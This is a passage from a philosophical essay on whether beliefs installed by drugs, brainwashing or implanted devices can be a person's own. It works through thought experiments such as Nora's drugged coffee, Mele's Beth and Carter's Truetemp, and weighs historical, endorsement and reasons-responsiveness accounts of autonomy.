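The authors allow that consent can make a directly induced change intelligible. Suppose a patient with anorexia agrees to brain stimulation because she wants to stop caring so much about keeping her weight low. If the treatment works, she can understand the change through her earlier wish, although she can't follow how the electrodes caused it. Consent does less to make the change intelligible for the Nora who took the drug to please her partner. The patient objected to the desire she wanted to lose, whereas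 Nora only wanted peace at home. If her partner had been a keen hunter, the same motive would have led her to take a drug with the opposite effect.

It also matters whether an intervention affects a person's traits or her values. Pugh and colleagues describe a 70-year-old man who, as a side effect of brain stimulation, developed sexual urges he deplored. He could still weigh them against the relief of his symptoms. But if a treatment makes a patient apathetic, she may not care that it did, and her doctors can learn much less from her wish to continue. For the same reason, the approval Nora gave her new belief over breakfast would count for less the more of her values the drug had altered.

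By contrast, Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill argue in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self* (2016) that bioethicists have worried too much about whether a treatment breaks the continuity of a patient's life. Someone who has had obsessive-compulsive disorder for many years would best preserve the continuity of her story by keeping her compulsions, but she might be more truly herself without them. They conclude that the true self depends on how the person is at a given time.

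Pugh and colleagues agree about the example, since people can reject large parts of their own history. However, they think that if only present values count, a person has nothing to test them against. The worry comes from Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope, who point out that someone struggling to work out which of her desires are authentic gets little help from being told that any desire she endorses on careful reflection is authentic. She also needs to know whether the reflection is her own.

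Drugs make this worry more pressing. A thorough enough drug could change Nora's opinions of meat, her parents' work and her own past overnight. Her beliefs would all fit together the next morning, and no test that considered only that morning could detect that anything had gone wrong. So a person's past must matter at least as a check on how their present values arose, even if they don't have to remain faithful to it.

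The coherence account has more trouble with a patient who moves back and forth between two sets of values, each coherent in itself, as some people with anorexia do. Nyholm and O'Neill had suggested giving more weight to the values that other people widely accept as reasonable. Pugh and colleagues, who defend the coherence account, admit that they have no easy answer, but they object that this suggestion would let doctors present paternalism as respect for the patient's autonomy. In a reply, Nyholm and O'Neill (2017) favour the state of mind in which the patient and her family can more easily share values, if this helps them get on, but they advise families to let her decide what those values mean to her. It is hard to see how this would work for Nora, whose partner is vegetarian and whose family farms cattle.

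### False stories and lives without one

Suppose nobody ever tells Nora about the coffee, and she decides that a documentary she saw in the spring has finally sunk in. Her story is coherent and gives her conviction a meaning, but it is false. *Memory-Modulation* describes the psychologist Jerome Bruner's view that no autobiography is the real one and that each is just one possible way of making a life cohere. If he is right, it is hard to say what is wrong with Nora's. Velleman's view leaves more room for criticism. He thinks people can partly make themselves what they say they are, since thinking of oneself as interested in jazz may help make one interested in it. But he also thinks that believing one is Napoleon will not make one Napoleon. Nora's story is like the Napoleon case, because nothing she says now can make the documentary the cause of her belief.

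This is a problem for anyone who thinks that the harm of an induced belief is the loss of meaning. On that view, the drug would do Nora no harm until somebody told her about it, and the kindest thing would be to keep it secret. Leuenberger doesn't have to accept this, because she doesn't claim that loss of meaning is the only harm, and she notes that some narrative theorists require a person's story to be accurate. But the objection needs that accuracy requirement. If what matters is that Nora *understands* herself, and not just that she feels she does, then the harm begins on the first morning, before anyone tells her about the drug.

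Galen Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, rejects both the claim that human beings experience their lives as narratives and the claim that doing so is essential to living well. He thinks there are "deeply non-Narrative people" and good ways to live without a narrative. Mackenzie (2010) explains that he relies on a contrast between Diachronic people, who think of their present self as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, and Episodic people, who don't. Lukić (2024) allows for a very small number of exceptions to the narrative view but denies that Strawson offers a valid alternative to it.

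An Episodic Nora might feel no need to reconcile this morning's conviction with what she thought at twenty, but she could complain about the drugged coffee as strongly as anyone else. So damage to a life story can't be the whole of the harm, even if few people are Episodic. Velleman's version of the objection is less vulnerable to Strawson's criticism, because he thinks people understand themselves largely through small, unconnected stories, some covering no more than answering the phone. On his view, even an Episodic Nora would want to know why she had just pushed away her plate.

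Losing the meaning of something can also be a relief. The woman who is irritable before lunch is glad she doesn't need to examine her marriage every time she is hungry. Leuenberger notes that some patients in psychotherapy may benefit from learning about the biological basis of their disorder, because they blame themselves less and find the disorder easier to work on. Nora, too, might be glad to hear about the coffee if the new belief had been making her miserable. She could stop searching for the insight behind the belief and might find it easier to drop. In that case the biochemical explanation would help her regain authority over the belief. Sam's case is different because he wanted to keep what he lost.

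### Self-understanding and self-government

If Velleman is right, self-understanding is part of autonomy, because to govern oneself is to be guided by it. He bases this on the claim that all action aims at intelligibility, but a reviewer of his book *How We Get Along* questions how much that claim explains, and asks why a norm built into agency should be any less mysterious than one built into the world. Michael Bratman offers an alternative. According to *Normativity and self-relations* (2014), which criticises both philosophers, he holds that people with incoherent attitudes fail to govern themselves, whereas Velleman holds that they are less intelligible to themselves.

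These two failures can occur separately, at least for a single belief. Nora can't explain the belief whose argument she has forgotten, though it is her own, and she can explain the belief she got from the drug she chose, though it isn't her own. So being able to understand why one has a belief is neither necessary nor sufficient for the belief to be one's own.

Living in accordance with one's own character may be good for a person in its own right. Pugh and colleagues, following John Stuart Mill, suggest that it can make a life better even when the life is no more pleasant. This value is close to what Enoch calls non-alienation.

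Self-understanding also helps people govern themselves, because someone who knows where a belief came from knows where to look for a mistake in it. The Nora who credits the documentary might check the film's claims about farming, find them accurate, and become surer of a belief the film did not give her. One such error leaves most of her life under her control. But if she were wrong about the sources of most of her convictions, or didn't know them, she couldn't tell which convictions to re-examine when something went wrong, and she couldn't count on still holding them when she made plans. It would then be hard to say that she was governing her own life.

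## Beliefs installed by a process that goes round one's thinking

If something can be wrong with Nora's beliefs even when they all fit together, the problem must lie partly in how she got them. Several philosophers have tried to say which ways of acquiring beliefs are bad.

In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr retells an influential story by Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she believes that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and then brainwashers who give Beth Ann's values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript, which she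 would not otherwise have done.

Ann and Beth now have the same values, yet Ann's devotion to work seems to be her own and Beth's does not. Their present states of mind cannot explain this difference, because they are the same in the relevant respects. *Internalists* about autonomy or responsibility hold that only the present state of mind counts, and *externalists* deny it. Harry Frankfurt, who thought that wholehearted endorsement makes a desire a person's own, was an internalist. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as holding that, if someone's attitudes are well integrated, "it makes no difference" to his responsibility how he came to have them. An internalist must therefore say that Beth is as responsible as Ann for what she does that evening.

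### Mele's two conditions

*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) sets out Mele's two-part explanation of what went wrong with Beth. A person is compelled to have a value or desire if she acquired it in a way that *bypassed* her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her capacity to assess and revise her own values, and if the bypassing has left her practically unable to *shed* it. She is practically unable to shed a value when nothing she could voluntarily do would free her of it and nothing else will. Mele writes about values and desires, but he takes valuing something to include believing it to be good, and a moral conviction like Nora's plainly bears on what she values.

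Both parts are necessary: the process must bypass the person's thinking, and the person must be unable to shed the result. Martin Luther is supposed to have told the Diet of Worms that he could do no other. Even if he couldn't have shed his convictions, they were presumably his own, because he had come to them by thinking. If someone had instead slipped a desire into his mind that he could drop as soon as he noticed it, this would have done little to reduce his control over his life.

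Mele also makes two exceptions. The bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it herself. It also doesn't count if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the new one, unless these too are unsheddable products of bypassing she never asked for.

The exception for what people arrange themselves causes trouble in another of Mele's own cases. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and decides she should end it, but she can't get rid of the craving. Weimer points out that on Mele's definition she is not under compulsion, since the craving came about through her own powers of decision, although Mele says that she no longer governs herself in this respect. Weimer therefore adds a condition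 on how a person *keeps* an attitude. The person must be able to recognise when new information calls for a review, carry out the review rationally and act on the result. If someone had shown Luther good evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on, and he had been unable to take it in, his inflexibility would look much less like self-government.

Mele requires that a responsible agent *lack* a certain kind of history, not that she have a past. He imagines a woman, Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of values, all of which she can shed at will. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, he thinks she may be responsible for the first thing she does.

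### How she would feel if she knew

John Christman also thinks that an attitude's origins matter, but his test is how the person would react to learning about them. On his view, a person's attitude is autonomous if she can reflect on it adequately, which includes being able to imagine an alternative, and if she would not feel alienated from it when reflecting in light of a reasonably accurate account of how it developed.

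Christman illustrates this with a woman who was severely abused as a child and who, after coming to terms with the abuse, has rejected many of the traits and skills she owes to her abuser. She loves playing the piano but doesn't remember that the same person taught her. If someone told her, she would feel alienated from her playing too. Christman concludes that she isn't autonomous in this respect, even though she plays contentedly without knowing who taught her.

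The test gives different results for the same drug in the same coffee. A Nora who is proud of her family's cattle farm would probably feel violated to learn where her new conviction came from, but a Nora who has cared about animals since childhood might be pleased to have it, however she got it. The test is a reasonable way to measure whether an attitude suits a person's deep commitments (Enoch's non-alienation), but a poor way to detect interference. Weimer observes that a person's reaction depends on her present state of mind, so the test can fail in cases of psychological twins. Once Beth has Ann's values, she thinks that philosophy deserves all her time, and she may well be grateful to the dean when she learns what he did.

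### The man with a thermometer in his head

Most of this debate concerns responsibility for actions. Carter (2020), in *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, argues that a belief also needs a kind of autonomy to count as knowledge. The argument starts from an example that Keith Lehrer published in 1990. Without Mr Truetemp's knowledge, a surgeon implants a tiny device in him that measures the temperature very accurately and makes him think of the reading. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer, because the device also makes him accept the thoughts without reflection. He thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, and the question is whether he knows it.

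Most epistemologists say that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though the device is reliable. Lehrer says this is because he lacks the further belief that the process producing his thoughts is reliable. William Alston says that he lacks any belief that could serve as a good reason for thinking it is 104 degrees. Carter imagines an upgraded device that also supplies whichever belief Lehrer or Alston requires. It makes Truetemp believe that it is 104 degrees, makes him believe something that supports this, and makes him base the first belief on the second. If he didn't know the temperature before the upgrade, it is hard to see how the added belief could give him that knowledge.

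John Greco and Duncan Pritchard have a different explanation, which this upgrade doesn't affect. They say knowledge must come from a person's own cognitive abilities, and that a disposition counts as such an ability only if it is properly integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. On Greco's account, it must at least be sensitive to the person's other ways of forming beliefs. Truetemp's disposition is not, because the device alone controls his temperature thoughts. So Carter imagines an even better device, which rewires Truetemp's mind until the new disposition is integrated with everything else. Truetemp arguably now has an ability, but the device is making him use it.

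Carter thinks that anyone could construct a similar counterexample to any condition that concerns how well a belief connects with the truth. A philosopher then has three options. She can look for a condition of this sort that no device could satisfy, accept that Truetemp knows the temperature, or say that knowledge also requires something else, which Carter calls *epistemic autonomy*. Carter takes the last option, while the critics mostly prefer one of the others.

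### Choosing the procedure oneself

Carter compares Truetemp with a driver to test whether Truetemp's problem is that he didn't consent. If someone forces hallucinogenic drugs on a woman and puts her behind the wheel of a moving car, she isn't responsible for crashing it. If she chose to take the drugs, she is responsible, although by the time of the crash she has no more control over her mind than in the first case. But even if Truetemp had willingly paid a scientist to experiment on him, that would seem to make no difference to whether he knows the temperature.

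Mele's distinction between direct and indirect responsibility helps explain why. The driver is responsible for the crash because she is responsible for taking the drugs, and people who are responsible for a choice are also responsible for its foreseeable results. But being responsible for a choice does not make the resulting beliefs knowledge. Truetemp's reasons for paying the scientist might have been curiosity or money, and neither is evidence about the temperature.

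But some reasons for consenting do bear on the truth. In *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of the 2022 book in which Carter develops the argument, Tweedt compares the implant to a class taught by a professor whom the student takes to be reliable. The student accepts what she hears more or less passively and still comes to know it. If Truetemp agreed to the device because he had good grounds for thinking it accurate, perhaps he is like the student. Carter concedes something close to this. Paying for the operation isn't enough, he says, but it might matter if Truetemp also came to know in detail how the device works. His knowledge of the device would then help him, though, rather than his having chosen it, because he would be in much the same position if he had learned all this after someone implanted it against his will.

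Nora's knowledge of her drug doesn't help her in this way. She expected it to convince her that eating meat is wrong, and she would have expected this whether or not eating meat is wrong.

### Carter's definition

Carter next adapts Mele's twins to knowledge. In this version, Ann and Beth both believe that Cicero's scribe was called Tiro. Ann read it in a book. Scientists brainwashed Beth until her psychology about Roman history exactly matched Ann's. Carter says that Ann knows who Cicero's scribe was and that Beth "is, at best, a Truetemp". If that is right, whether a person's belief has the autonomy that knowledge requires depends on more than her present state of mind.

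Carter argues that a person's reaction to learning the history of her belief can't settle whether it is knowledge. Imagine that a meteorologist treated Truetemp badly when he was a child. He discovers that his good belief about yesterday's temperature came from a meteorologist, and he feels alienated from it. Christman's test would deny that he knows what the temperature was. Or imagine that Truetemp is an enthusiast for merging people with machines, and is delighted to learn about the implant. His taste in philosophy shouldn't decide whether he knows that it is 104 degrees. Mathematics is a problem too, because people can't realistically imagine an alternative to a truth that could not have been otherwise. These are good objections to using the test for knowledge. They are much weaker against the test as an account of which traits a person can live with, which is closer to what Christman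 had in mind.

Carter therefore returns to Mele's two conditions and asks whether the person could shed the belief. In another variation, Truetemp can easily drop his belief about the temperature by judging it false. He examines it, free of the device's influence, learns that the mechanism behind it is reliable, and keeps it. Carter thinks he may well know the temperature now, even though the belief began by bypassing his thinking, because the device is no longer the reason he still has it.

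The simplest version of the definition says that a belief lacks autonomy when the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her cognitive faculties and so left her unable to shed it. Carter makes three changes:

- Surgeons might implant the device in a newborn baby, who has no faculties for it to bypass. The definition therefore covers processes that *pre-empt* a person's faculties as well as those that bypass them.
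- Truetemp might approve each belief before the surgeons install it, but do so while very drunk, or while shut in a room with no books or computer, where all he can do is flip a coin. He uses his faculties in a trivial sense, but this shouldn't help. So Carter replaces faculties with *competences* in Ernest Sosa's sense, which people exercise only when they are in proper shape and properly situated, as a competent driver needs to be awake and on a normal road.
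- Almost any belief is sheddable in some remote possibility, for instance if lightning struck Truetemp in just the right way. The definition therefore asks whether the person could shed the belief *easily enough*.

On the final definition, a person's belief lacks epistemic autonomy if and only if she acquired it in a way that (i) bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences and (ii) thereby left her unable to shed it easily enough. This is more lenient than it looks, because a belief is autonomous if reasoning produced it, however immovable it has since become, or if brainwashing produced it but the person could easily drop it.

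Tweedt objects to the second kind of leniency. A device that took over Truetemp's whole mind could also make him give up beliefs when he had enough evidence against them. Carter denies that Truetemp is autonomous when remapped in this way, but the definition seems to imply that he is. Tweedt recommends dropping the clause about shedding and judging beliefs by their history alone. This would be a serious drawback, because someone who had examined an implanted belief thoroughly and found excellent evidence for it could then never make it her own.

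### Whether knowledge needs an extra condition

Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, thinks that Carter has overlooked a condition on knowledge that no device could make someone meet. According to Sosa, a person knows something when her belief is accurate and its accuracy manifests her competence, as an archer's hit manifests skill when it isn't due to a lucky gust of wind. In the cases where Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, the accuracy of his belief doesn't manifest his competence, so Sosa can already say that he lacks knowledge. Carter might reply that a sufficiently clever device could make Truetemp manifest competence. Sylvan answers that this is incoherent, just as it would be incoherent for a device to compel someone to have a belief that meets Carter's own definition. Whatever protects that definition from cleverer devices also protects Sosa's condition.

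Sylvan's argument is persuasive, but it mainly changes the explanation of what is wrong with Truetemp's belief, since both sides deny that the original Truetemp knows the temperature. If Sylvan is right, the belief is defective because Truetemp doesn't hold it in response to reasons, which is close to what Moran and Boyle would say, and having the wrong sort of past is not a separate defect. Sylvan accepts that a belief's autonomy depends on *why* the person holds it, but takes this to be a matter of her present rational basis for the belief rather than its causal history.

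Sylvan is also unconvinced by the case of Cicero's scribe. If Beth's state of mind duplicates Ann's, then Beth's belief manifests her rational capacities as much as Ann's does, and Sylvan sees no reason to deny that Beth knows about Tiro. The scientists would merely be an unusual cause of her rational belief. Sylvan compares Beth to a dutiful citizen of North Korea who trusts state television out of patriotism but can still learn the local weather from it.

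The comparison is imperfect, because the weather report carries information about the weather, whereas the scientists could just as easily have given Beth a false name for the scribe. Beth may also lack knowledge for a more ordinary reason. If her psychology matches Ann's, she presumably seems to remember reading about Tiro in a book she never opened, and many philosophers would deny that a false memory can be someone's evidence for something she knows. Either way, the example doesn't show that autonomy is a further requirement.

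Other critics accept that Truetemp knows the temperature, at least after the upgrades. Tweedt raises this possibility by analogy with an artificial heart. A patient with an artificial heart still pumps blood, so perhaps a man with a well-integrated artificial sense still knows things. Graham (2024) is also not convinced that Carter has established an autonomy condition, though *The self saves the day!* assumes one in order to discuss what makes knowledge valuable. Carter's cases establish at most that a belief can be true, reliable and well supported by the person's other beliefs and still have too little to do with her own thinking.

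### Nora's drug, chosen and unchosen

Nora either took the drug knowingly or drank it unknowingly in her coffee, and in each case she either could or could not easily give up the resulting belief. Carter's definition and Mele's account of compulsion agree on two of these four combinations and can disagree on the other two.

| | Carter's definition | Mele's account |
|---|---|---|
| She chose the drug and can shed the belief | autonomous | no compulsion |
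| She chose the drug and can't shed the belief | not autonomous | no compulsion, since she arranged it |
| Someone drugged her coffee and she can shed the belief | autonomous | no compulsion |
| Someone drugged her coffee and she can't shed the belief | not autonomous | compulsion, unless her other attitudes support the belief |

Nora was sober when she chose the drug, and she used her judgment, but only on her relationship and the drug's likely effects. She didn't use her competence to judge whether eating meat is wrong, so by Carter's standard the drug bypassed it. If she can't shed the belief, she resembles Alice. She may be content with it for years, but if she ever concludes that it is mistaken, having asked for it won't help her get rid of it. Mele's account fits the question of whether she can complain about what happened, while Carter's fits the question of whether she is entitled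 to be confident in her belief about meat.

If Nora can't shed the belief she got from the drugged coffee, the two accounts usually agree that it isn't her own. But if she has cared about animals since childhood, Mele's second exception may apply. This is odd, because the drug bypassed her thinking as completely as it would have if she had loved cattle farming. Her old concern for animals makes the belief suit her, but she still didn't reach it by her own thinking, and she couldn't change her mind if she found good reason to.

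The sheddable belief that the coffee gave Nora is the hardest case. Carter's definition counts it as autonomous from the moment she wakes up, before she has thought about it. This doesn't mean she knows that eating meat is wrong, since knowledge requires more than autonomy. Still, it seems too soon to call the belief autonomous. In Carter's own example, Truetemp was able to drop his belief, but he had also examined it and found grounds for keeping it. Sylvan suggests that a belief amounts to knowledge only if the person shows competence either in forming it or in maintaining it. On that view, Nora wakes up with a belief that she is free to make her own, and it becomes hers if she thinks the question over and finds reasons that persuade her.

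It may be hard to tell whether this second look is independent of the drug. If the suffering of farm animals, which she has long known about, first strikes her as a convincing reason at breakfast, she may have noticed something she used to overlook, or the drug may have biased her judgment. Schwengerer argues in *Partially Autonomous Belief* that bypassing comes in degrees, and cites experiments on how people judge whether statements are true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people simple claims such as "Lima is in Peru" in colours that were easy or hard to read. They accepted the easy-to-read claims more often. In another experiment, people rated unfamiliar sayings as more accurate when they rhymed, at least if nobody had warned them about the effect. The colour of the print has no connection with the truth, so to the extent that it influences readers' judgment, it bypasses their competences,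 although they also use their memory and reasoning. Schwengerer concludes that such beliefs are partly autonomous and that only some of them amount to knowledge. If the drug merely made one familiar argument feel weightier, Nora's belief would belong in the same category, and most readers would share her condition in a milder form.

### What parents install

A child acquires many convictions without her consent and before she can assess them. If bypassing a person's thinking disqualifies a belief, it seems to disqualify many of the beliefs we get from our upbringing. For example, until the night of the drug, Nora thought there was nothing wrong with eating meat, and she thought so because she grew up on a cattle farm.

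Carter added the clause about pre-emption to cover babies with implants, but it also applies to upbringing. It doesn't rule out most of what parents teach, because even a small child has some ability to learn from people who are usually right, and adults often abandon what their parents told them. But if Nora absorbed a conviction before she could question it, and no argument could weaken it now, it fails Carter's definition as completely as a belief from the coffee. Her parents' good intentions don't change this, just as the dean's wouldn't have.

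The equivalent problem about responsibility has divided critics and defenders of externalism. Everyone's initial character is a matter of luck, but unless nobody is ever responsible for anything, children at some point become responsible for what they do. Cyr argues that a child at that point does not differ relevantly from Beth after the brainwashing, since both act from values they played no part in forming. So Beth can be responsible for reviewing the manuscript, though less so than Ann, who has had years to shape and endorse her values. On this view, a bad history reduces responsibility without removing it. Cyr treats a sudden religious conversion in the same way.

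Michael McKenna makes a related point about children. If a child's starting values are a matter of dumb luck, it shouldn't matter whether he got them from his parents or from manipulators. Mele replies with the example of Mickey, a kind little boy just short of the age of responsibility. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele offers reasons why it seems unfair to blame him. Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some control over the values that the manipulators erased. The new values are also very unlike his old ones, and without the manipulators he would hardly have done anything so nasty. Mele admits that he has no theory of how children become responsible in the first place.

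Mele is right that upbringing differs from the drug. Nora's parents gave her beliefs when she had few others, and she grew up testing them, to some extent, against her own experience, while the drug overwrote the result. Carter's book makes a similar allowance for devices. As Tweedt reports, Carter holds that someone with an implant from birth can have real know-how through it, because she has had time to calibrate it and learn when it misfires, whereas someone who received it recently cannot. Tweedt objects that this reduces autonomy to how well a person has developed a skill. For beliefs the allowance seems reasonable, but it depends on what a person did with the time she had. If Nora never asked herself whether her parents were right about meat, her old belief gained nothing from having been held so long. A week after the coffee, she may have tested the new belief more than she ever tested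 the old one.

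## The case that non-rational change can leave a belief one's own

If the beliefs Nora got from her parents can be her own, perhaps we should judge whether any belief is a person's own by how they relate to it now. If Nora approves of her new conviction about meat, and can weigh the reasons for and against it as well as anyone else, it may not matter much that a drug caused it.

### Standing behind an attitude

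Frankfurt compared two addicts who crave the same drug. One is content with his craving, and the other wishes he were rid of it. As Knutzen (2020) explains in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, each man's craving is in an obvious sense his own, but Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict's craving is also an alien force, "external" to his will. Since neither man reasoned his way into his craving, the difference between them must lie in what each thinks of it now.

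Gerald Dworkin held a similar view. He defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them, or try to change them, in light of one's values (quoted in Knutzen 2020, *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*). He also required "procedural independence", meaning that the person's reflection must be free of coercion and manipulation. If Nora stands behind her new belief, Frankfurt can call it hers whether she chose to take the drug or it was put in her coffee. Dworkin can agree in the first case but deny that the belief is hers in the second.

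On theories like these, each person decides which beliefs are her own. She doesn't need a respectable history or a coherent life story, and experts can't overrule her by saying that a conviction she has lived by for thirty years isn't really hers because of how it began.

However, Frankfurt and Dworkin were thinking mainly of desires, and people endorse their beliefs much more easily. The unwilling addict can crave heroin and reject the craving because wanting something doesn't commit him to thinking it good, whereas believing something commits a person to its truth. If Nora asks herself whether she approves of her belief that eating meat is wrong, she will think about meat, conclude that eating it is wrong, and so approve of the belief. Almost any belief would pass this test, except those a person has but can't avow, like the therapy patient's belief that someone betrayed her.

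Nora might also approve of her belief because it is good to have. If she chose the drug, she already approved of the belief in this way before taking it, but that approval had nothing to do with meat. The drug produced both the belief and her approval of it as true.

### Implanted endorsement

The usual counterexample to endorsement theories is a device that installs an attitude together with the person's approval of it, much as the dean's brainwashers did to Beth. Requiring the person to approve of her approval doesn't help, because the device can install that too. In the case of beliefs, no special device is needed, because an ordinary belief-inducing drug already installs the approval along with the belief.

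Frankfurt could accept the result. Dworkin could say that the device violates procedural independence. That is more plausible, but then endorsement no longer explains what is wrong. Dworkin also needs to say which influences count as manipulation, and he can't define them as the ones a person would reject, since the device ensures she rejects nothing. The condition also doesn't obviously cover accidents. Suppose a pharmacist mixes up two bottles and Nora wakes up convinced and content. Nobody has coerced or manipulated her, but she is in the same state as if somebody had drugged her coffee on purpose.

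Delusions raise the problem without a device or a manipulator. An illness can make someone act on thoughts she rejects, or it can distort the judgment by which she accepts or rejects them. Ayob, in *Delusions and Personal Autonomy*, discusses the second possibility. We can't always discount a deluded person's approval on the ground that she would withdraw it once she was well, because some people don't withdraw it. Rod Harvey, who has had a diagnosis of manic depression since the late 1980s, keeps his dose of mood stabilisers low because he values his experiences of communing with angels. He knows he takes risks when manic. When a television interviewer asked whether he regretted being born with the condition, he said no, "not for a second".

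Ayob asks whether an endorsement theorist can still explain why delusions undermine autonomy. One explanation Ayob considers is that deluded people can't reason. But José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes reasoning consistently from fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, and many people with delusions do reason consistently, building elaborate systems that accommodate awkward facts. What they fail to do is respond to evidence, and Ayob doubts that an endorsement theorist is entitled to hold this against them. A man who believes that trees speak to him may treasure the sense of communion with nature this gives him, and he would lose something he wholeheartedly values if he followed the evidence. To deny that he governs himself, the theorist would have to rank responsiveness to evidence above everything else he cares about, but on an endorsement theory that ranking is supposed to be his to make.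 Besides, many people without any diagnosis ignore evidence against their favourite beliefs.

Another explanation is that delusions stop people from making sense of their lives. Some people find psychosis shattering, but Ayob cites a psychiatric patient who called her episode an "incredible mystical experience" and still described it that way more than eight years later. She said it had made sense of everything that had ever happened to her. Ayob infers that distress can damage autonomy, whether or not a delusion causes it. People who want a value-neutral theory of autonomy should therefore accept that some deluded people are autonomous. Frankfurt seems willing to accept this. In a reply to Susan Wolf, he held that someone whose life is warped by irrational forces may still be free.

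Ayob's argument is strong as a claim about how people run their lives but weaker as a claim about single beliefs, because believing something means thinking it is true. The man who thinks that trees speak to him is therefore committed to caring whether they do, however little he values evidence in general. If nothing he learned about trees could change his mind, he has lost some control over that belief, and one can say this without telling him how to live. Harvey's case is different because he endorses a life that includes these experiences, and he could consistently do so while doubting that there were any angels.

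### Being able to respond to reasons

The man with the talking trees might also explain away everything anyone told him, and sincerely find it all unconvincing. His belief would then fit what *he* took to be reasons. Susan Wolf and Knutzen think this inner fit is not enough for autonomy, which depends on a capacity to recognise and respond to the reasons that really bear on one's choices and attitudes. Knutzen calls theories that leave this capacity out "formal".

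Knutzen's first argument against formal theories is that autonomous people are responsible for their choices, in the sense that others can credit or criticize them. Someone who wholeheartedly endorses her choices but can't see what makes them good or bad is like a blindfolded person throwing darts. Her throws may reveal what she was aiming at, but she deserves little credit for a hit. Knutzen also asks us to imagine a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. We would have more reason to let her do it if she were sensitive to what was at stake than if she merely had a settled outlook of her own.

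A second argument concerns ignorance. Someone who smokes without knowing that it is dangerous is less autonomous than someone who smokes knowing the danger. Knutzen thinks the same is true of a smoker who knows all the medical facts but can't see why they give her any reason to stop. Formal theorists can usually accept the first claim but not the second, and Knutzen finds no principled reason to treat them differently. Michael McKenna avoids the problem by denying both claims. In his example, Tal gives his sick friend Daphne poison from a mislabelled bottle, and McKenna says that Tal acts autonomously because he follows his own principle of trying to help. Knutzen replies that what Tal cared about was helping Daphne, and he didn't help her.

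Knutzen adds that Tal's mistake would reduce his autonomy equally whether the label was an accident or part of a plot. If interference and bad luck can do the same damage to a person's capacities, then a chemical could presumably also repair them. Suppose Nora's pride in her parents has always stopped her from thinking about how farm animals live. Whenever the subject comes up, she gets angry and changes it. Then she takes a drug that calms this anger, reads the arguments on both sides, and concludes that eating meat is wrong. The drug gave her no evidence, but she has now considered the question properly for the first time, and it would be strange to call her new belief less her own than the one she had been protecting.

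That drug removes an obstacle and leaves the question open, so another farmer's daughter might take it, read the same books and decide that her parents were right. The drug Nora took in the original story gave her an answer, and it would have given her the same answer whatever she had read. So capacity theories offer a good defence of some non-rational changes, but not of the induced belief that the objection is about. This is so even if eating meat really is wrong and Nora used to be blind to it, because giving her the right answer on one subject doesn't improve her ability to find right answers, any more than telling a pupil the solution teaches him algebra.

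Knutzen distinguishes having the capacity to respond to reasons from exercising it well, and thinks both belong to our idea of autonomy. The drugged Nora has the capacity, but she didn't exercise it in forming her belief about meat. Knutzen also thinks the origin of a commitment matters. In the article's example, doctors must decide whether to give a blood transfusion to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who would have refused it. Her wishes carry less weight if she acquired her faith because someone drugged or manipulated her.

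### Diane

A drug that removes an obstacle leaves the person to do the thinking afterwards, whereas Diane, who meditates in Gertler's counterexample to Moran, does the thinking first and needs help with the next step.

At the first stage, Diane studies the arguments against free will and finds them compelling. She concludes that nobody deserves praise or blame, tries to persuade her friends, and resolves to stop condemning people. One day she sees an oil company executive leave his parked SUV. She feels a surge of indignation and scratches the car with her keys, thinking "he's got it coming!" At the second stage, she realises that her attitude doesn't match her conclusion, and she takes up mindfulness meditation to change it. Meditators observe their thoughts and feelings with detachment, which reportedly makes them less inclined to treat those feelings as justified. At the third stage, after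 long practice, Diane no longer feels indignant or thinks that anyone deserves blame.

Meditation isn't reasoning, and it gave Diane no new argument about free will. On Moran's view, she therefore only *controlled* her attitude and had no authority over the change. Gertler argues that the resulting belief is still her own, because her reasons both explain and support it. She took up meditation because she wanted to believe what the evidence supported, and she came to doubt moral responsibility because she thought the evidence supported that doubt. Her own values guided the process, and it seems appropriate to admire her for it. By the usual tests of responsibility, she is responsible for her belief. Gertler adds that it doesn't matter whether meditation really works this way or only acts as a placebo, so long as Diane had good grounds for trusting it.

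To show that the change belongs to Diane in particular, Gertler imagines that Diane also brainwashes a friend into agreeing with her. Diane would be responsible for the friend's belief, but the friend wouldn't hold it for any reasons of her own. In Diane's case, the person who changed the belief is also the person whose reasons supported it.

A defender of Moran can agree that the belief is Diane's but deny that meditation made it hers. She had to judge what her reasons favoured before she could meditate towards it, and Gertler grants that at some point those reasons must have moved her directly. The defender can say that Diane made up her mind when she made that initial judgement, and that meditation only removed what was stopping her conclusion from taking hold.

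Tristram McPherson raised another objection to Gertler with a character called Bad Diane, who has the same mixed attitude as Diane and sees the same mismatch but doesn't care. The two seem equally good at judging the evidence. If so, Diane is better only at deciding what to do about her attitude, not at working out what is true. Gertler replies that rational agency includes both abilities. That is fair, but Moran claimed that failing to believe what one concludes is already a failure of *reasoning*, and having a good plan for dealing with that failure doesn't show that it didn't happen.

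Much depends on what Diane would do if she found a flaw in the arguments. Gertler supposes that she would change her mind, either at once or by another deliberate effort. If she would change it at once, then she now has the authority Moran values, and meditation helped her regain it. If she would need another long course of meditation each time, her belief would follow her reasons only indirectly. She would then be more like the juror who can't shake his belief in the defendant's guilt, though she would have a better way to change her belief.

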